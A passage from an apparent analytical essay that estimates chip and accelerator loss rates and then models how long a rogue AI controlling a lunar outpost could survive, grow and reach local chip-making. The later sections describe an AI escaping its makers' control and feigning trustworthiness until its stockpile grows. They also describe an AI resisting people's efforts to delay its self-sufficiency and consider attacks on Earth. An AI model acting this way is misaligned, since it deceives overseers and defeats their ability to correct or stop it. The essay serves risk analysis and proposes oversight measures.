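Running chips cooler and slower is the simplest way to stretch a stock that can't be reordered. A chip's power use rises roughly with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so cutting both by 20% roughly halves the heat and keeps 80% of the speed. If this lowers the chip's temperature from 80°C to 50°C, the Arrhenius formula predicts that failures will be about eight times rarer for a failure process with an energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, but only 2.5 times rarer at 0.3. Even at the lower speed, each chip does more work over its life if its failure rate falls by more than a fifth.

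Light use also makes chips last longer. *EcoServe* (2025) estimates that a processor ages by only 0.8 years over five years in a typical cloud server. Some chips can adapt as they wear. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) reviews methods that predict which circuits are slowing down, so that the chip can adjust to a safer operating speed.

Keeping spares unpowered stops most wear-out. Suppose an outpost has 1,000 accelerators, needs 500, and loses 5% of the working ones each year. If it runs all of them, the number falls to 500 after about 14 years. If it runs 500 and stores the rest, losing 0.5% of the stored ones each year, it can keep 500 working for 19 years. The first plan yields more computing in total, because storing a chip only delays its work when failures are purely random. Storage is worthwhile when wear-out is serious or when the outpost needs a steady minimum of computing. Robots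 would still have to take the controllers out of storage every decade or so and rewrite their flash memory.

Salvage can recover good parts from broken machines, such as a working processor from a board with a dead capacitor. But an accelerator's memory and processor share one package, and separating them would probably ruin both. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, also warns that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

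It may be better to keep using damaged accelerators. *Oobleck* (2025) models chips designed to lose only part of their performance when something breaks. If each fault reduced a chip's performance by half, a data centre would need half as many replacements, and if it reduced performance by a third, only a third as many. Most accelerators can't tolerate faults this well, so the outpost would need chips designed to do so from the start.

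Using few part types lets each spare replace more of the parts in use, but one hidden defect, like the one in Titan's resistors, could then ruin the whole stock. Stocking two interchangeable versions from different makers would be a sensible compromise. The owner should also run everything for a few months before launch. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that nearly all the worst memory errors in an early dataset from Delta came from a single GPU, and that most appeared during testing.

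### Loss rates to plan with

Byrnes, who imagines an AI running on the chips people left behind, says GPUs are reported to last for decades. Claims that they last only a few years are at least as common. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, but that estimate combines physical wear with obsolescence, and an outpost that can't buy newer chips has no reason to retire an old one that still works.

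Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the popular claim that these GPUs last three years at most to an anonymous source in a tweet. He notes that Google reports running eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. By his reading of data from the Titan supercomputer, more than 90% of the best-cooled GPUs were still working after six years.

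Byrnes is probably right about some GPUs but has no direct evidence for most. At a loss of 3% a year, 54% of a stock would survive 20 years, and at 10% a year, 12% would. Both calculations assume that wear-out never sets in. No modern accelerator has been run hard for 20 years, because none is that old.

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. They apply to electronics kept at steady temperatures and shielded from radiation, with robots that can swap boards, and they exclude accidents such as a rover crushing its controller.

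| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control board in use | 0.5% a year | 2% | 5% |
| Accelerator in use, first ten years | 0.5% a year | 3% | 10% |
| Spare in cold, dry storage | 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 2% |

The low and high figures for control boards correspond to 50 chips at about 10 and 100 FIT. For accelerators, the low figure matches Delta's replacements, and the high one comes from counting every GPU and memory fault in the Llama 3 run as permanent. The storage figures are the least certain because they are based on experience with sturdier parts.

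Accelerators more than ten years old need a separate assumption about failure rates. If 3% of the working accelerators failed each year for the first ten years and 10% each year after that, about a quarter would still work after 20 years.

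## How long a stockpile could carry an outpost run by a rogue AI

Suppose a company puts an AI on the Moon to run a mine and its workshops. The AI starts acting against its makers' wishes, and the company can't regain control. Earth stops sending cargo, but nobody attacks the site. How long the outpost lasts and how much it can build then depend on the electronics it already has.

In the examples below, the outpost has 100 tonnes of machines with an electronics fraction of 5%, a 10-tonne stockpile of spare electronics, and 1,000 accelerators that run the AI. These are round numbers and do not describe any planned site.

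### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots that keep the AI systems running. An outpost living off a stockpile doesn't meet this definition, even if the stockpile lasts a century. To meet it, the outpost would have to make its own replacements for everything that breaks, including the accelerators.

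Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. She expects companies to automate software research and physical production at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent along the way. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work by the early 2030s. Within a year or two of that, it might control enough robots to run the factories that make its chips.

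In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't spread that widely. He thinks robot hands are far from matching human ones, and that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots. He also doubts that AI would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps chip plants running.

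The need for huge numbers of robots matters much less off Earth. The slow version of the plan by Metzger and colleagues ends with only 60 robots. But Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. An outpost would have nobody to hire, so its machines would have to do all of the work from the day the cargo stopped.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything in a sector without people, however slowly. Adequacy is a better target for a cut-off outpost than matching human industry. A lunar chip plant that made a few hundred working controllers a year would not be viable as a business, but it could keep a small outpost running.

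Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, compares an unaided AI on Earth with one in space. He asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard it would be for AI to acquire 21 technologies it would need to maintain itself. In four of five runs, the models rated space without human help as the hardest case, with most of the technologies taking a century or more. In the fifth, space without human help was rated the easiest case and full human help the hardest. Yamakawa suggests reasons why space might be easier, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer causes of breakdown. But the model more likely misread the scale, since it rated almost every technology as harder to acquire with human help. He warns against putting much trust in these ratings, and they are very weak evidence either way.

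### What robots could do in 2026

Robot makers are producing far more humanoids than they were a year ago. They shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*), and Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments have quadrupled. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot in California, and Musk says customers could receive some next year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

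Sellers reports that most of these machines are still in labs and showrooms. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year but only a few thousand are working. Agility Robotics, which Nexithon credits with the longest commercial record in the field, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and took in $174,362.

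The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in September that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), which uses the slogan "robots making robots". At that pace, the plant would reach its yearly total in about 208 eight-hour shifts. For now, though, the robots only assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*.

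Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly, so he should probably move somewhat towards Cotra's view. He also said he would watch cost and ease of repair, but a robot in a showroom is not evidence about either.

Ease of repair matters most to an outpost. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If 60 robots each broke down once a week, the outpost would make about 3,100 repairs a year. At four hours each, the repairs would take only about 3% of the robots' working time. But if each repair used an imported three-kilogram actuator, the outpost would need more than nine tonnes of actuators a year, nearly the mass of its whole stockpile. If the outpost could make its own motors and each repair needed only a 100-gram circuit board, it would use about 310 kilograms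 of boards a year and the stockpile would last 32 years.

### Scavenging on Earth

Byrnes, the physicist who thinks a much simpler chip supply chain is possible, has described how an AI might survive on Earth without people. He was answering a commenter who argued that robots and solar panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months if that industry collapsed.

Byrnes asked the commenter to suppose that all humans die at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and another panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. There are usable GPUs in houses along every street, and hundreds of millions more in data centres. Byrnes accepts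 that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but thinks it would have enough time.

The commenter replied that the electricity grid would fail within days and the AI would soon have no power. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. The commenter then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Byrnes made the stronger argument in this exchange, but it depends on what people would leave behind. The AI he describes can multiply without making complicated goods, because millions of companies have already made them. It would also find wafers, vacuum pumps, machine tools and bottles of acid, which would help it build a chip plant.

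Off Earth, the AI has only the cargo. Past missions have left nearly 200 tonnes of hardware on the Moon, but most of it is crashed rocket stages and dead landers with very few useful chips. Adding a third robot takes a set of electronics from the stockpile, and running a second copy of the AI takes accelerators that the first copy could have used. On Earth, Byrnes's two robots could fail at a chip-making step for 50 years and then look for another laboratory to strip for supplies. At the outpost, each failed attempt uses up materials that may be irreplaceable.

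The outpost's closest equivalent to Byrnes's street of houses is its own broken equipment. A failed accelerator board still has dozens of power transistors, which a careful robot could remove and use to build motor controllers. The AI couldn't make accelerators from motor controllers, though.

### The accelerators the AI runs on

The outpost has to manage its stock of control electronics, which run its pumps, furnaces and robots, separately from its stock of accelerators. If the control electronics run short, the AI could use vacuum tubes, relays or crude local chips for some of their work, but no simple device can replace the accelerators.

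Losses of 5% a year would leave about 600 of the 1,000 accelerators after 10 years and 360 after 20. The 9% rate below is pessimistic because it counts every GPU and memory fault in Meta's Llama 3 training run as a permanent loss.

| Yearly losses | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 40 years | Software gain needed to do the original work after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
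| 3% | 740 | 540 | 300 | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 600 | 360 | 130 | 2.8 times |
| 9% | 390 | 150 | 23 | 6.6 times |

Better software could make up for many of these losses. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to begin by distilling itself into smaller models and making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but she thinks these improvements would eventually run out. The outpost would need a 6.6-fold gain to offset 20 years of the worst losses in the table. AI developers have made bigger gains within a few years, though they had far more computing power for experiments than the outpost would.

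The AI also needs a minimum number of accelerators to run at all. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. The outpost would start with enough accelerators for 62 such sets, each able to handle many tasks at once. At losses of 9% a year, it would be down to its last set after about 44 years, and at 5% after about 81. Halving the size of the model would add only seven years at the higher rate.

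Wear-out would probably shorten these times. If accelerators failed at 3% a year for the first ten years and 10% a year after that, the last full set would stop working after about 46 years. The AI could last much longer by keeping most of its accelerators switched off in cold storage. At those rates, a running accelerator lasts about 16 years on average, so running 100 at a time would use up about six a year. If 0.5% of the stored ones also failed each year, the supply would last roughly a century, but the AI would have only a tenth of its computing power from the start.

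Accelerators also add a lot of mass and power demand. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms on Earth and draws about 10 kilowatts. Servers for 1,000 accelerators would have a mass of 16 tonnes, more than the whole stockpile of spares, and draw about 1.3 megawatts. The rest of the outpost would need around 830 kilowatts, if it used as much power per tonne as the first landing planned by Metzger and colleagues. More than half of the outpost's electricity would therefore go to running the AI. Power is an easier problem than chips, though, because solar cells are among the first things a lunar industry could make.

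### Holding its size

If the AI never expands the outpost, it needs spare control electronics only for repairs. At a loss rate of 2% a year, the middle estimate for control boards, the machines would use 100 kilograms a year and the 10-tonne stockpile would last 100 years. But spares also fail in storage. If a share *s* of them fails each year, the time becomes

*T* = (1/*s*) ln(1 + *sS*/(*fdM*0))

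where *S* is the stockpile, *f* the electronics fraction, *d* the loss rate and *M*0 the mass of the outpost. With *s* at 0.5%, the stockpile lasts about 81 years. The high estimates, 5% in use and 2% in storage, give about 29 years. The low ones give over 300, which is not a serious prediction because no one has ever stored a chip for even a quarter of that time.

In the middle case, the accelerators fail first. If the AI ran all of them from the beginning, it would lose its last full set after about 46 years, while the stockpile still held several tonnes of spare controllers. The outpost might then have working robots but nothing capable of directing them. A sensible AI would therefore put most of its accelerators into storage early, even though it would then think more slowly.

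Holding out on its stockpile gives the AI decades, but it has little to gain from mining during that time. The time is useful mainly for working on a chip plant or waiting for something on Earth to change.

### Growing until the electronics run out

An outpost that doubled in mass every year would use up its 10 tonnes of spares in about a year and a half, when it had grown to about 290 tonnes. Even an outpost that imported only bare chips would have to stop growing within eight years, at under 20,000 tonnes. In both cases the AI would still have no more than its original 1,000 accelerators.

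This limit matters for claims about what an escaped AI could do from space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes an AI that colonises space and then attacks Earth with a laser whose beam is wider than the planet, or with a meteorite. To match the sunlight that reaches Earth, such a beam would need about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Even if solar panels produced a kilowatt per kilogram, which is better than today's, the panels alone would have a mass of 170 billion tonnes. A cut-off outpost could not build nearly that much without making its own electronics. Moving an asteroid would take far less machinery, so the limit is much less reassuring about that kind of attack.

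Growth does help if the AI wants a chip plant, because 290 tonnes of machines can support a larger plant than 100 tonnes can. But growing to 290 tonnes leaves no spares, so at a loss rate of 2% a year the outpost would shrink back to 100 tonnes in about 53 years. The AI would do better to stop growing once it had enough workshops for the chip plant.

### Trying to reach local chip-making

The third option is to use the stockpile to keep the outpost running until it can make chips. The plan by Metzger and colleagues lands between 12 and 41 tonnes of cargo over several generations of equipment and ends with full self-sufficiency. If a rogue AI received all that cargo at once, would it be enough?

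By mass, a stockpile could be large enough to last until the outpost makes its own chips. Landing the cargo early does not change how much electronics the machines need. Suppose the outpost received 41 tonnes but followed the slow version of the plan, which uses 12. It could set aside five of the other 29 tonnes to equip a 100-tonne industry, in case local electronics production started late. If the remaining 24 tonnes were all spare electronics, they would cover repairs for about 50 years at the high loss rates and about 160 years at the middle ones. The slow version reaches local chip-making in about a decade, so this leaves room for many failures.

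Choosing the cargo is much harder. In the original plan, each shipment can reflect what went wrong in the previous generation. Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to need time to find methods that suit the Moon, but a stockpile has to be chosen before those methods are known. Suppose a chip plant needs 200 different imported items. If the planners have a 99% chance of getting each one right, they have about a 13% chance of getting them all right. An AI could work around some mistakes, but probably not a missing ingredient for the gate insulation.

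Some items also spoil. Photoresist landed at the start would be useless by the time the first lithography machine was ready a decade later, so the AI would have to make its own or bring ingredients that keep.

The 12-tonne version is especially fragile because it starts with one metals refinery and one machine for making solar cells. If the refinery failed early, there would be no metal for a replacement. A second copy of both machines would add only about 1.2 tonnes, and any planner who expected a cutoff would include them. But the people who loaded the ship would have been planning for regular deliveries, so unless the AI had influenced the cargo list, its stockpile would have been chosen with those deliveries in mind.

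The AI could do the work of the plan's operators on Earth if it had the designs stored. It would be less able to replace the specialists who know how real chip plants go wrong.

Even a successful chip plant would at first make only simple controllers, which would end the shortage of control electronics but not replace the accelerators as they failed.

The AI might not have to make anything as advanced as an H100, however. Intel's Pentium 4, a desktop processor from 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at about 1.5 gigahertz, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at about 1.7 gigahertz. By transistor count and clock speed, some 2,200 Pentium 4s would match one H100, but they would draw about 120 kilowatts instead of 0.7. Replacing the last set of 16 accelerators would take about 35,000 processors and two megawatts, plus roughly 30,000 memory chips of the same period to hold the model.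 The replacement would be slower than the original accelerators, because moving data between so many chips takes time. A modest plant could plausibly make these 65,000 chips, if it can make chips that good.

The hard part is going from simple controllers to chips like those. Earth's industry took 29 years to get from Intel's first processor in 1971 to the Pentium 4, with thousands of companies working on it. The AI would already know what works, which should save a lot of time, but it would have one small plant and a few dozen robots. If it made simple chips in year 12 and needed another 29 years to reach the more advanced ones, it would have about 20 accelerators left by year 41, assuming 9% yearly losses.

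A different kind of computer might avoid this race. Byrnes notes that brains show it is possible to grow computing devices from plants and oxygen, perhaps in vats tended by robots. Cotra also takes biological or semi-biological machines seriously as a route to self-sufficiency. A lunar outpost has no plants and would need to extract carbon from polar ice. Unless its cargo included a biology laboratory, this route looks harder there than building a chip plant.

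### Chip supply as a hold over the AI

If the AI can't make chips, whoever controls the supply has some power over it. Yamakawa argues that, for AI in general, people can bargain with it while it depends on them to maintain its hardware, so they may choose to delay its self-sufficiency. He adds that an AI that wants to continue existing may resist the delay, which could turn a useful dependence into a lasting conflict. Cotra's definition similarly implies that an AI that wiped out humanity before it could sustain itself would destroy itself too.

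Researchers have published very little on the off-Earth case. *ai takeover using space assets*, a 2026 essay, notes that work on AI takeover includes little dedicated treatment of space systems, and the essay itself covers hijacked satellites, not industrial outposts. Most of what follows therefore extends arguments about Earth.

Earth's power to withhold chips matters most before the outpost becomes fully self-sufficient. Metzger and colleagues expect a self-sufficient industry to triple its energy use every year and so pass that of the United States within 11 years of the end of their plan. They warn that the first nation to control such an industry would keep a permanent lead over any that started later. An AI in control of one would have the same advantage, and Earth could no longer gain anything by withholding chips.

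A cutoff also works slowly. Even without spares, half of an outpost's control electronics would still work after 34 years at a loss rate of 2% a year, and half of its accelerators would survive for about 14 years at the middle rates. A blockade would do almost nothing for a government that needed to stop a rogue AI within months. It would be more useful for limiting the AI's growth while the government prepared another response.

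A large stock might also exist for legitimate reasons. SpaceX's planned lunar satellite factories, for example, would need a steady supply of AI chips. If one of them built just 10 gigawatts of satellites a year, at one kilowatt per accelerator, it would use about 190,000 accelerators a week. An AI that seized a week's supply would have 190 times the computing power assumed here. At 9% yearly losses, the extra accelerators would also add about 56 years before it was down to its last set.

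Regulators may have trouble limiting such stocks. Leicht's *escape velocity* argues that data centres on the ground are one of the few things keeping AI within reach of public policy. *OuterSpace and AI*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns that orbital data centres may be going up faster than the rules that govern them. Both are concerned mainly with the companies and countries that own the hardware, but the same gap in oversight would matter if an owner lost control, because there might be no independent count of the accelerators on site.

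A patient AI could weaken Earth's hold on the outpost without growing. After a cutoff, it could keep the outpost small and store most of its accelerators, though its stock would keep shrinking while Earth's technology improved. Patience before the cutoff is more worrying. If deliveries double every year, each year's cargo is about as large as all the earlier ones combined, so an AI that behaved well for one more year would roughly double its stock. This would give it a strong reason to seem trustworthy while the stockpile grew.

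Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover would try to become self-sufficient, and that people could watch for steps in that direction. At an outpost, these might include requests for crystal growers or for far more spare accelerators than the failure records justify. Honest site managers would ask for some of the same things, because a reserve protects against a lost ship as well as a deliberate cutoff.

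On the Moon, the simplest precaution would be to leave the AI's accelerators on Earth and have it control the robots by radio, as human operators do in the early generations of the Metzger plan. The round-trip delay is only about 2.5 seconds, and people could cut the link at any time. The outpost would then have controllers but nothing that could run a large model, unless it was also assembling AI satellites. This would not work in the asteroid belt, where the round trip can take half an hour or more, so the accelerators would have to be on site.
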